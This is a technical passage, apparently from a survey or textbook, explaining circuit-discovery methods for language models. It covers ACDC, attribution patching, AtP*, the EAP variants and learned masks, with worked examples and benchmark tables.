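ACDC recovered many of the components in manually found circuits, but Conmy and colleagues describe it as not robust. It consistently missed negative name mover heads, and not only when the search used the logit difference. KL divergence should do better, since removing a negative head also moves the predictions away from the model's, but the search found these heads only at very low thresholds. With τ = 0.0575, it returned nine heads, none of them negative. With τ = 0.00398, it found negative heads 10.7 and 11.10, but in a circuit of 443 edges that also included heads outside the manual circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11. A researcher who did not already know about the negative heads would have had little reason to pick them out.

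The second failure occurred on two models whose correct circuits are known. Conmy and colleagues built them with Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The first model tracks the proportion of "x" tokens in a list, and the second reverses a list. With corrupted-input ablation, ACDC scored 0.68 on the first and 0.20 on the second, on the scale described above, where 0.5 is chance. With zero ablation, it recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero. Conmy and colleagues also had to randomise the position embeddings in the corrupted inputs, because the search otherwise missed every component that depended only on position.

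On IOI, however, zero ablation lowered ACDC's score with KL divergence from 0.87 to 0.54. Its success on compiled models may also be weak evidence about trained ones, since *InterpBench* (2024) argues that Tracr's transformers are too unrealistic for tuning or judging discovery methods. The right form of ablation therefore depends on the model, and a trained model has no known circuit against which to check the choice.

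### The reset-network control

Choosing which parts of a network to ablate is a form of fitting, so a flexible search might build a "circuit" for a behaviour that the network does not have. To test for this, Conmy and colleagues shuffled the query, key and value weights within each layer, along with any MLP biases. This destroys the learned algorithm but preserves simple statistics such as the average size of the activations. They then ran each method on these reset networks, using the original trained model's predictions as the target. If a method matches those predictions, its choice of ablations is producing the behaviour.

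Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two other methods on induction. Subnetwork probing trains a mask over the nodes by gradient descent, and Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) ranks the nodes by a gradient-based score. All three methods reached a much lower KL divergence on the trained model than on the reset network, so all of them were detecting real structure in the trained model. However, both other methods also lowered the KL divergence on the reset network with zero ablation, and subnetwork probing still did so to some extent with corrupted inputs. Conmy and colleagues concluded that these two methods were somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that do not exist.

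This counts in ACDC's favour, but the control only tests whether a method reports circuits that don't exist. A method could pass it and still miss negative heads or one member of every redundant pair.

### Learning a reusable pruning policy

ACDC starts its search from scratch for each behaviour. In May 2026, *MechRL* treated edge removal as a skill that a neural network could learn once and apply to new behaviours. The network, called a policy, removes edges from the graph of GPT-2 small. It learns by reinforcement learning, trying sequences of actions and adjusting its choices to earn more reward.

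For each behaviour, a gradient method first ranks all the edges and keeps the top 3,000 as candidates. The policy receives a description of every candidate, including its estimated importance, the layers it connects and whether it is still present. It can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove all the remaining edges that leave one node, or stop. Deletions are permanent, as in ACDC. When the policy removes a batch, it rescores the remaining edges after each pick, so it may avoid deleting two edges that can substitute for each other.

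After each action, one run of the model measures faithfulness as f = 1 − KL/KL_cut, where KL_cut is the divergence with every edge removed. The reward is the change in

Φ = (1 − k/3000) − 5 · max(0, f* − f),

where k is the number of edges left and f* is a target. In the experiments, the target was the faithfulness of the full candidate set. Removing 30 edges earns 30/3000 = 0.01. If f is already at or below the target, a further drop of 0.002 cancels that gain. Unlike ACDC's threshold, this penalty applies to the accumulated loss, so a long series of small losses is as costly as one large loss.

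The experimenters trained the policy on twelve behaviours, four versions each of IOI, Greater-Than and docstring completion. They then froze it and applied it to seven other behaviours, running it several times on each and keeping the most faithful circuit. They also tried a "warm start", which continued training on the new behaviour for 80 iterations. The table compares the circuit sizes with those from ACDC and gives faithfulness in brackets.

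| New behaviour | Frozen policy, edges | Warm start, edges | ACDC, edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronouns | 628 | 390 (0.995) | 67 (0.94) |
| Subject-verb agreement | 480 | 440 (0.937) | 163 (0.91) |
| Acronyms | 491 | 445 (0.957) | 103 (0.94) |
| Simple syllogism | 1,175 | 290 (0.920) | 108 (0.93) |
| Opposite syllogism | 779 | 700 (0.943) | 155 (0.92) |
| Capital cities | 753 | 650 (0.892) | 113 (0.72) |
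| Multiple choice | 819 | 700 (0.933) | 217 (0.94) |

The frozen policy's faithfulness was 0.997 for gendered pronouns but only 0.826 for the simple syllogism. A comparison with policies trained from random weights on each behaviour gives better evidence of transfer, because after 200 iterations their circuits were still 1.3 to 3.3 times larger than those from the warm start. The policy had also learned more than the ranking it was given. In nine of the ten behaviours tested (seven new and three from training), its circuits were at least as faithful as the same number of top-ranked edges.

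ACDC nevertheless found much smaller circuits, and missed the faithfulness target of 0.9 only on capital cities. Reuse did not save computation either, because the warm start alone took about 40,000 model runs per behaviour, more than ACDC needed for any of them. The policy also depends on the gradient ranking to make the problem small enough. For induction, the candidate set would have needed about 16,000 edges to contain a faithful circuit, so the experimenters left that behaviour out.

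## Attribution patching as a gradient estimate of activation patching

ACDC runs the model again for every edge it tests, so its running time grows with the size of the graph. Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching every node from three passes through the model. It uses gradients, which measure how fast the metric changes when an activation changes slightly. The estimate is exact if the metric depends linearly on the activation, but can be badly wrong otherwise.

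### The head importance score

Researchers were ranking attention heads by gradient several years before ACDC. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, wanted to know how many heads a trained transformer could lose. They multiplied the output of each head h by a mask variable ξₕ, which is 1 in the ordinary model and 0 if the head is removed. Their head importance score is the average size of the gradient of the loss L with respect to this variable:

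Iₕ = E | ∂L/∂ξₕ | = E | Aₕ · ∂L/∂Aₕ |,

where Aₕ is the head's output. The second form follows from the chain rule, because a small change in ξₕ rescales Aₕ. Michel and colleagues took the absolute value for each input before averaging, so that positive and negative contributions would not cancel out. One forward and one backward pass per input score all the heads.

With this ranking, they could remove up to 20% of the heads from a translation model and 40% from BERT, an early language model, without a noticeable loss of performance. Performance fell sharply when they removed more. The gradient ranking also worked better than ranking heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone. Pruning research still uses such scores. For example, *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) combines head importance with a measure of entropy.

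The importance score Iₕ is a gradient estimate of zero ablation. Setting a head's output to zero changes it by 0 − Aₕ, so the estimated change in loss is −Aₕ · ∂L/∂Aₕ, which has the same size as the term inside Iₕ. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced attribution patching as a fast approximation to activation patching. The method replaces the zero with the node's value on another prompt, so the estimate is specific to the difference between the two prompts. A head whose output is the same on both prompts can have a high importance score, but its attribution patching score is zero.

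### Deriving the estimate

Let a be a node's activation on the clean prompt and a′ its activation on the corrupted one. Write m(a) for the metric as a function of this activation, with the clean prompt fixed and everything downstream recomputed. Activation patching measures m(a′) − m(a). A first-order Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

m(a′) ≈ m(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇m(a),

and therefore

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∇m(a).

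For example, suppose the activation has two dimensions, with a clean value of (2, 1), a corrupted value of (0, 2) and a gradient of (0.5, −0.3). The estimated effect is (−2 × 0.5) + (1 × −0.3) = −1.3, so patching this node should lower the metric by about 1.3.

The calculation needs three passes for each pair of prompts:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store every activation.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every activation.
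3. Run a backward pass from the metric on the clean prompt and store the gradient at every activation.

One backward pass is enough because backpropagation starts at the output and uses the gradients at later activations to compute those at earlier ones, producing every gradient on the way to the input. All the estimates start from the same unpatched run, so they can share this pass. Each additional node requires only a subtraction and a dot product.

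Nanda gives the example of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads. On a prompt of 100 tokens, patching each head at each position takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass uses about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, which makes attribution patching roughly 30,000 times faster. The speedup is greater for smaller units such as neurons, because there are more of them to patch. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

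Because attribution patching is linear, the estimates for all the heads in one layer add up to the estimate for the layer's whole attention output. Estimates from different layers do not add up in this way, because part of an early head's effect passes through later heads.

Nanda's original version patches in the other direction, from the clean run into the corrupted run, and takes the gradient on the corrupted run. The formula is otherwise the same, but the two versions can give very different estimates when the metric is not linear.

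### Saturation

Suppose the metric equals the activation up to 1 and stays at 1 for higher activations. Its slope is then 1 when the activation is below 1 and 0 when it is above 1.

| Clean value | Corrupted value | True effect | Slope at clean value | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 1 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.2 |

In the second row, patching removes the entire behaviour, but the estimate is (0 − 3) × 0 = 0. This error is called saturation: the clean value lies on a flat part of the curve, so the gradient there is zero and does not reflect the drop further down. In the third row, the estimate is 11 times too large because the gradient does not reflect the flat part ahead. Averaging the gradient along the path between the two values would correct both errors. Some other methods change the rules of the backward pass instead.

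If researchers use attribution patching to choose candidates and then test those candidates with activation patching, they will discover that the third node matters little, but they will probably never test the second node. Nanda therefore recommends attribution patching for generating hypotheses and considers false negatives more serious than false positives.

Larger changes are more likely to run into such curves. Nanda compared the estimates with real patching on IOI in GPT-2 small. They were good for head outputs, queries, keys, values and attention weights, and for most whole layers, but bad for the residual stream and the first MLP block. Nanda thinks this block acts partly as an extension of the token embedding. There are only about 50,000 possible tokens, so there may be no meaningful straight line between them.

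Layer normalisation is a particular problem for the residual stream. Because it fixes the vector's length, a small change along the vector's own direction doesn't affect the result, so the gradient in that direction is zero. One remedy is to treat the scaling factor as a constant. In a simple geometric model, Kramár and colleagues found that this improves the estimate if the clean and corrupted vectors have similar lengths but very different directions, but often makes it worse if the vectors are close together, as they are for most smaller nodes.

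An inaccurate estimate can occasionally be useful, for example when backup heads hide the effect of patching a name mover. Nanda points out that the backup heads' response is strongly non-linear, so a linear estimate is unlikely to capture how they cancel the effect. It will probably still identify the name mover as important, although it may get the direction of the effect wrong.

### Why KL divergence has no gradient at the clean run

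Conmy and colleagues recommended KL divergence for ACDC, but it does not work with attribution patching on the clean run. The KL divergence from the clean output is never negative and is zero on the clean run, so the clean run is a minimum, where the gradient of a smooth function is zero. Attribution patching then estimates every node's effect as (a′ − a) · 0 = 0, however much the node's activation differs between the prompts.

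For example, suppose a model chooses between two names and gives the right one a probability of 0.9. A patch that lowers the logit difference by 1 reduces this probability to about 0.77 and raises the KL divergence from 0 to about 0.06. The first-order estimate of that increase is 0, because the KL divergence grows with the square of the change when the change is small.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) avoided the problem by using task metrics such as the logit difference. Taking the gradient on the corrupted run would also avoid it, since the KL divergence from the clean output is generally not at a minimum there.

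The logit difference suits attribution patching because the method is linear. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend this metric because most patching effects are linear and additive in the logits, whereas log probability can saturate. Kramár and colleagues instead used the negative log probability of the right token, partly because the logit difference depends on which wrong answer is chosen. Their results therefore do not rely on the metric most favourable to attribution patching.

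### Two causes of missed nodes

Kramár and colleagues looked for important nodes that attribution patching ranked too low and identified two common causes. Their improved method, AtP\*, has a correction for each.

The first cause is saturated attention. A head turns its query and keys into a score for each position, and a softmax converts the scores into attention weights that sum to 1. If only one key changes, its weight is an S-shaped function of its score, almost flat where the weight is near 0 or 1. Suppose a token's score exceeds the combined score of the alternatives by 8 on the clean prompt and falls 2 below it after patching. The token's attention weight drops from 0.9997 to 0.12. The slope at the starting point is about 0.0003, so the linear estimate of the drop is about 0.003 instead of 0.88.

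AtP\* recomputes the attention softmax exactly. For queries, it combines the corrupted queries with the clean keys, calculates the new attention weights, and multiplies the change in weights by the gradient with respect to the weights. It treats only the part of the model after the softmax as linear. Keys are harder because each key affects the weights for many queries, and recomputing all the weights separately for every key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. But changing one key leaves the other weights in the same proportions to each other, so a shortcut reduces this to the square of the length. The correction for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

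The second cause is cancellation. A node can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these effects may have opposite signs. If the direct effect is −1 and the indirect effect is 0.9, the total is −0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total becomes −1 + 0.99 = −0.01, a tenth of the true size.

The correction, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers. Each time, it blocks the gradient through one layer's contribution to the residual stream. It then combines the resulting estimates Îₗ as

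GradDrop score = E[ Σ |Îₗ| / (L − 1) ], summed over all layers l.

The divisor is L − 1 because blocking the node's own layer always gives zero. In the example, suppose the model has 12 layers and the indirect effect passes through only one of them. Blocking that layer leaves the direct effect of −1, blocking the node's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten leaves the estimate at −0.01. The score is (1 + 10 × 0.01)/11 = 0.1. It matches the size of the true effect only by coincidence, but the node no longer ranks near the bottom.

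Kramár and colleagues checked this explanation on the three neurons that GradDrop improved most. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, compared with a median of 0.77 times among neurons with any direct effect. This suggests strong cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

### Tests on Pythia models

Kramár and colleagues measured how many forward passes each method needed to find and verify the nodes with the largest true effects. They tested four Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and treated each neuron, query, key, value and head output at each token position as a separate node. The prompts included one IOI pair, one pair for naming a city's country, one pair of unrelated text passages, and larger sets of 120 IOI pairs and 100 pairs that tested the choice between "a" and "an".

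Plain attribution patching needed fewer passes than the alternatives, which included patching nodes in random order and patching them in groups. AtP\* improved on it, although the paper shows the gains only as curves of compute used and gives no single figure. For attention nodes in the largest model on the city prompt, most of the improvement came from recomputing attention. GradDrop moved the worst-missed neurons much higher in the ranking, but its extra backward passes add a fixed amount of compute that the improvement does not always justify. It also helped less across many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair.

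| Setting | Recommended method |
|---|---|
| A single prompt pair | AtP\* |
| Many pairs, attention nodes | Attribution patching with recomputed attention |
| Many pairs, neurons | Plain attribution patching |
| Whole layers or groups of layers | Ordinary activation patching, if affordable |

The methods worked only somewhat worse on the unrelated passages, so they do not seem to need carefully matched prompts. But on IOI, AtP\* was noticeably worse at predicting the effect of patching clean activations into corrupted runs, and Kramár and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation.

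They judged success by agreement with activation patching of single nodes, not with manually found circuits, so even a perfect score would not show that the method can find components hidden by self-repair. They also assessed only the ranking of the nodes, not the size of the estimated effects.

### Checking for missed components

Researchers who patch only the top-ranked nodes cannot tell whether an important node is ranked lower. Kramár and colleagues therefore added a statistical check that does not use gradients. They patch random subsets of nodes, each containing about 1% or 3% of the total, and compare the subsets that include a given node with those that don't. If the metric changes by −0.7 on average when the subset includes the node and by −0.2 when it doesn't, the node's estimated effect is −0.5.

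For each node outside the top K, for example the top 1,024, the check then tests the hypothesis that the node's effect is at least θ in size. The smallest θ that the data can rule out for all these nodes is an upper bound on the effect of any node the ranking left out, at a chosen confidence level such as 99%. More samples tighten the bound. With many prompt pairs, the check takes much less compute than patching all 1,024 top nodes on every pair, because each random subset can use a different pair.

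The bound assumes that the effect of patching several nodes together is roughly the sum of their separate effects. If nodes interact, the estimate for each one is off by its total interaction with the other nodes, multiplied by the share of nodes in each subset. Small subsets limit this error, but they include each node less often, so the check needs more runs to reach the same confidence.

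## Edge attribution patching and integrated gradients

Attribution patching in its basic form scores nodes. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same estimate to edges. The score of an edge from node u to node v is

EAP score = (z′_u − z_u) · ∇ᵥm,

where z_u and z′_u are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇ᵥm is the gradient of the metric with respect to the input of v on the clean prompt. A negative score means that corrupting the edge should lower the metric, so the edge supports the behaviour.

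One backward pass gives the gradients for every edge because the input of v is the sum of earlier nodes' outputs. A small change on any edge into v changes that sum by the same amount, so all the edges into v share one gradient. Suppose the gradient at v's input is (−0.4, 0.3). If head A's output changes by (1, −2) between the prompts and head B's output changes by (0.5, 0), the edge from A scores −1.0 and the edge from B scores −0.2. GPT-2 small has 157 node outputs and 445 inputs that receive them (432 head inputs, 12 MLP inputs and the final output). Two forward passes give the 157 differences, one backward pass gives the 445 gradients, and each of the 32,491 edge scores is the dot product of a difference and a gradient.

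### From scores to a connected circuit

Syed and colleagues keep the k edges with the highest absolute scores, but the resulting circuit may not be connected. A head with outgoing edges but no incoming ones receives only corrupted input and contributes nothing. A head with no outgoing edges also contributes nothing. Hanna and colleagues therefore prune such nodes and their edges repeatedly until none remain, which can remove a large part of the circuit.

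Consider a graph with four edges and a budget of two.

| Edge | Absolute score |
|---|---|
| MLP 0 → head A | 0.9 |
| Head B → output | 0.5 |
| Embedding → head B | 0.4 |
| Head A → output | 0.1 |

Suppose the two highest-scoring edges are MLP 0 → A and B → output. If only these are kept, head A has no path to the output and head B has no input, so pruning deletes both edges. Hanna and colleagues avoid much of this loss with a greedy search that starts from the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge into a node already in the circuit. In this example, the search picks B → output and then embedding → B, which form a complete path.

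The greedy search never leaves a node without an outgoing edge, but it can leave one without an input. If embedding → B scored only 0.05, the second choice would be A → output, and neither head would have an input. Hanna and colleagues think the best connected subgraph is probably too hard to compute exactly for large graphs.

Both procedures use the absolute values of scores, so they can keep components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. Selecting edges by their signed contribution would give a circuit that performs better but describes the model less completely.

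### Averaging gradients along a path

EAP has the same weakness as node attribution patching: if the gradient at the clean value is zero, so is the score. Hanna and colleagues' remedy, EAP-IG, borrows integrated gradients, a 2017 method for measuring how much each part of an input contributes to a prediction. It averages the gradient over N points between the corrupted and the clean input:

EAP-IG score = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/N) Σ ∇ᵥm(x′ + (k/N)(x − x′)), summed over k = 1 to N,

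where x and x′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. With N = 1, the only point is the clean input, and the formula reduces to EAP.

In the earlier saturation example, where the metric stops rising once the activation reaches 1, patching from 3 to 0 has a true effect of −1. With five steps, the formula uses the slopes at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, which are the right end points of five equal intervals. Only the first point lies on the rising part, so the average slope is 0.2 and the estimate is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. Using the intervals' midpoints instead (0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7) puts two points on the rising part and gives an estimate of −1.2.

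| Steps | Estimate with right end points | Estimate with midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 5 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| 10 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| 100 | −0.99 | −0.99 |

With more steps, both estimates approach −1, because the rising part makes up a third of the path and −3 × 1/3 = −1.

Unlike EAP, EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, because the gradient is generally not zero at the blended inputs.

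### Blending inputs or activations

In the example, the path runs through values of the activation being patched. EAP-IG blends the input embeddings instead, so every activation in the model changes at once, each along its own curve. The limit as N grows is therefore not guaranteed to equal the effect of patching any single edge. But EAP-IG is faster, because it needs only N forward and backward passes for a model of any depth.

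In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues proposed an alternative for circuits of sparse features. It blends each node's clean and corrupted outputs, which is closer to what activation patching does. Only nodes that the model computes in parallel can share a run, so the method works through the model one stage at a time. GPT-2 small has 25 stages (the embedding, 12 attention layers and 12 MLP blocks), so five steps would take 125 forward and backward passes instead of 5. Later work calls the two versions EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations.

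Hanna and colleagues found that the two produced about equally faithful circuits. They also tested a simpler baseline with no blending, which averages the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts. EAP-IG clearly beat this baseline on only one of six tasks, subject-verb agreement. Most of the improvement over EAP therefore seems to come from using a gradient away from the clean input, not from approximating the integral well.

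Integrated gradients usually needs 20 to 300 steps, but Hanna and colleagues got similar faithfulness from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) at every setting they tried from 3 to 50. Two steps were too few on the Greater-Than task, so they chose five to leave a margin, which makes EAP-IG about five times slower than edge attribution patching (EAP).

### Faithfulness on six tasks

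Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG with exact activation patching of every edge in GPT-2 small. They looked for circuits that contained 1–2% of the edges and recovered at least 85% of the model's performance.

| Task | Example | Faithfulness of the circuits |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | "John" or "Mary" | EAP and EAP-IG levelled off near 0.6, while exact patching soon passed 0.8 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" → "she" | EAP and EAP-IG exceeded 0.8 but trailed exact patching up to 500 edges |
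| Greater-Than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" → a later year | EAP-IG was about 0.1 ahead of EAP in small circuits |
| Capital to country | "Tirana, the capital of" → "Albania" | EAP-IG was at least 0.2 ahead of EAP at every size |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" → "are" | EAP failed completely below 1,000 edges, while EAP-IG did not |
| Hypernymy (naming a category) | "diamonds, and other" → "gems" | EAP-IG with KL divergence reached 1 with 2,000 edges, while EAP reached about half |

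EAP failed on subject-verb agreement partly because of disconnected heads. Pruning left no edges in its 100-edge and 200-edge circuits. EAP also missed the edge from the embedding to the first MLP block, which the model needs for this task and which the other methods scored highly.

EAP-IG fell short of exact patching most clearly on IOI, but only when Hanna and colleagues scored edges by logit difference rather than KL divergence. Its perfect score on hypernymy also calls for caution. Circuits from exact patching did not reach that score, so EAP-IG may have left out heads that lower the model's performance. Hanna and colleagues also tested GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B on 100 examples per task, without running exact patching. EAP-IG did better than EAP wherever the two clearly differed.

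### Why overlap does not establish faithfulness

Earlier work judged automated methods mainly by how many nodes or edges their circuits shared with manually found ones. Hanna and colleagues showed that a circuit can overlap heavily with a known one and still be unfaithful. The smallest EAP circuit to contain at least 90% of the nodes in the manual IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than reached 0.51.

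Overlap measures weight every edge equally, but a single missing edge can make a circuit perform much worse. Starting at around 250 edges, EAP's circuit for subject-verb agreement shared more nodes and edges with the exact-patching circuit than EAP-IG's did. EAP's circuit still performed much worse than EAP-IG's, probably because it lacked the edge from the embedding to the first MLP block.

Comparisons between tasks have the same problem. The circuits for hypernymy and for naming a capital's country had a node overlap of 0.58 (the number of nodes in both circuits divided by the number in either). The hypernymy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on hypernymy. Overlap is symmetric, so it could not have predicted this difference. Across all pairs of tasks, node overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86, mainly because circuits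 with very low overlap fail on each other's tasks and circuits with very high overlap succeed.

### Choosing a different path with EAP-GP

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, argue that the straight path in EAP-IG wastes steps on flat regions. For one edge in the IOI task, they found gradients close to zero in the first and last fifths of the path. Their method chooses the path step by step, starting at the clean activation γ₀ = z_u:

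γⱼ₊₁ = γⱼ − gⱼ / ‖gⱼ‖, where gⱼ is the gradient of ‖G(γⱼ) − G(z′_u)‖² with respect to γⱼ.

G(γ) is the model's output when the activation has the value γ, so each step moves in the direction that locally brings the output closest to the output with the corrupted activation. The edge score is still the difference between u's two activations multiplied by the average gradient at v, but the average is now taken along the new path.

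The theoretical case for this change is weak. Flat regions do not in themselves cause errors. In the saturation example, two-thirds of the path is flat, and the integral is still exactly −1. The new path also does not have to end at the corrupted activation, but the formula still multiplies by the straight-line difference, so the average no longer approximates an integral that equals the total change.

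The empirical results are better. The table shows Zhang and colleagues' faithfulness scores for GPT-2 small circuits with 2.5% of the edges, about 812.

| Task | EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Gender bias | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Capital to country | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Hypernymy | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Greater-Than | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

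EAP-GP's gain of nearly 18 percentage points over EAP-IG on IOI closes most of the gap to exact patching that Hanna and colleagues had found. But the gain does not hold for every circuit size or model. With 1% of the edges, EAP-IG was slightly ahead on IOI (0.43 to 0.41), and in GPT-2 XL the two methods differed by less than two points with about 2.4% of the edges. EAP-GP took 233 seconds on IOI, compared with 50 for EAP-IG and 13 for EAP. Using more than five steps sometimes made EAP-GP's circuits worse.

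### Separating token positions

EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-GP normally add up an edge's scores over all token positions. Haklay and colleagues' position-aware version, PEAP, gives each position its own nodes and edges. It uses the ordinary EAP score within a position and adds edges between positions for attention.

To score one of these edges, PEAP replaces a single key, value or query with its corrupted version and recomputes the head's output at the receiving position, including the softmax. It then multiplies the change in that output by the gradient with respect to it. PEAP treats only the part of the model after the head as linear, much as AtP\* does.

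The spans in a dataset schema let PEAP combine prompts of different lengths. For each prompt, PEAP adds up the scores of all token-level edges between two spans, then averages the totals over the dataset. A greedy search builds the circuit from spans. To test the circuit on a prompt, the researcher converts each span-level edge back into all the corresponding token-level edges.

Haklay and colleagues improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's schemas by marking the tokens to which the studied model's output was most sensitive. The Greater-Than schema had put all four digits of the start year in one span. With the marks, it separated the century from the last two digits, as the human schema did, and small circuits became more faithful.

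Position-aware circuits were smaller by orders of magnitude on Greater-Than. They were also much smaller at high faithfulness on IOI, in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, and on a gender-bias task in Llama-3-8B. In these comparisons, Haklay and colleagues measured faithfulness by how often the circuit predicted the same token as the full model. On IOI in Llama-3-8B, the automatic schemas slightly outperformed the human-written one, which came from research on GPT-2 small. The main restriction is that the spans must appear in the same order in every prompt.

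### The 2025 benchmark ranking

Mueller and colleagues found that gradient attribution and learned masks did best on MIB's circuit track. EAP-IG-inputs was the strongest EAP variant overall. The table shows average scores for methods that patch in activations from corrupted prompts, calculated from the scores in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). Each cell gives CPR, where higher is better, followed by CMD, where 0 is best.

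| Task (number of models) | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI (4) | 0.90 / 0.06 | 2.19 / 0.03 | 1.78 / 0.02 |
| Arithmetic (1) | 0.55 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.00 | 0.98 / 0.00 |
| Multiple choice (3) | 1.11 / 0.08 | 1.28 / 0.09 | 1.04 / 0.08 |
| Science questions (2, one on both sets) | 0.90 / 0.11 | 1.18 / 0.12 | 1.01 / 0.24 |

EAP-IG-inputs has the highest CPR on every task, but plain EAP does about as well on CMD for multiple-choice and science questions. The two scores must come from different circuits, because CPR can exceed 1 by no more than the CMD of the same circuits, and a CPR of 2.19 with a CMD of 0.03 would break that limit. Presumably the benchmark selects edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.

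Exact edge patching, which was feasible for only three model-task pairs, did not always beat its gradient approximation. Its CPR was higher than that of EAP-IG-inputs on IOI in GPT-2 small (2.30 versus 1.85), but lower in Qwen-2.5 on IOI (1.21 versus 1.63) and multiple choice (0.85 versus 1.16). Gradient scores for whole nodes gave the best CPR on multiple choice in Gemma and Llama, but on science questions in Llama their CPR was 0.26, about the same as a random ordering.

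### What ensembles added

The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task invited teams to improve on these results. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined several methods in three ways:

- The parallel ensemble averages each edge's scores from EAP, EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations. Averaging worked better than taking the highest or lowest score.
- The sequential ensemble uses EAP-IG-inputs scores as the starting point for a learned mask, which it then trains for 1,000 steps.
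- The hybrid ensemble averages the scores from all three gradient methods and the trained mask.

They tested the ensembles on IOI in GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5, and on multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5. The averages below come from the private test set.

| Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Parallel | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Sequential | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Hybrid | 1.83 | 0.03 |

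The comparison has to use these baseline figures. Arad and colleagues label their baseline scores as private-set results, but their EAP-IG-inputs scores for these three pairings match the public-set figures that Mondorf and colleagues copied from the original benchmark.

Averaging the gradient methods alone did not raise the mean CPR, because a large loss on multiple choice (from 1.15 to 0.79) cancelled a gain on IOI. The hybrid's gain of 0.24 came mostly from IOI in GPT-2 small, where CPR rose from 1.89 to 2.43. A CPR this far above 1 means the circuit overshoots the full model's performance, and CMD did not change, so there is no evidence that the ensemble reproduces the model more closely. Mondorf and colleagues also tuned the mask's training on validation data to improve both scores, and the hybrid takes far more computation than EAP-IG alone.

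Another team, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they selected edges. They recomputed the scores on different samples of the training data and discarded edges whose scores had an unstable sign. They then reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and filled the rest by absolute score. Arad and colleagues describe this submission's CMD scores as especially strong. For example, it scored 0.01 on IOI in Qwen-2.5. However, it scored 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama-3.1, worse than the 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs. A third team scored complete paths from input to output instead of single edges, and did well on IOI in GPT-2 small but poorly in Qwen-2.5.

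Arad and colleagues concluded that there was no clear winner and noted that the task had not compared running times. The method in *Matryoshka Attribution* has since outperformed all of these on CPR.

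## Learning a circuit as a trainable mask

EAP and its variants score every edge while all the other edges are intact, then keep the highest-scoring ones. The scores therefore do not reflect how one edge's importance changes once others are removed. A learned mask gives each node or edge a weight between 0 (ablated) and 1 (intact) and trains all the weights together, so each one adapts to the current values of the others. A circuit needs weights of exactly 0 or 1, which gradient descent cannot train directly because it needs quantities that change smoothly.

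### The hard concrete gate

To find out how many attention heads a translation model needs, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, multiplied each head's output by a gate. They trained the gates to keep translations accurate with as few gates open as possible. The number of open gates changes only in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient. To solve this, they used the hard concrete gate, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization*, had designed for pruning individual weights.

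A hard concrete gate is random during training. Each gate has one trainable parameter θ, and at every step the method draws a new number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

s = σ( [log(u / (1 − u)) + θ] / β )

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the temperature β controls how strongly s tends towards the ends of that range. The second line stretches the range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Without this step, z could come close to 0 or 1 but never reach either. With β = 2/3 and θ = 0, a draw of u = 0.5 gives z = 0.5, while u = 0.9 gives s = 0.96 and a stretched value of 1.06, so z = 1. The probabilities depend on θ as follows.

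| θ | Chance that z = 0 | Chance of a value in between | Chance that z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
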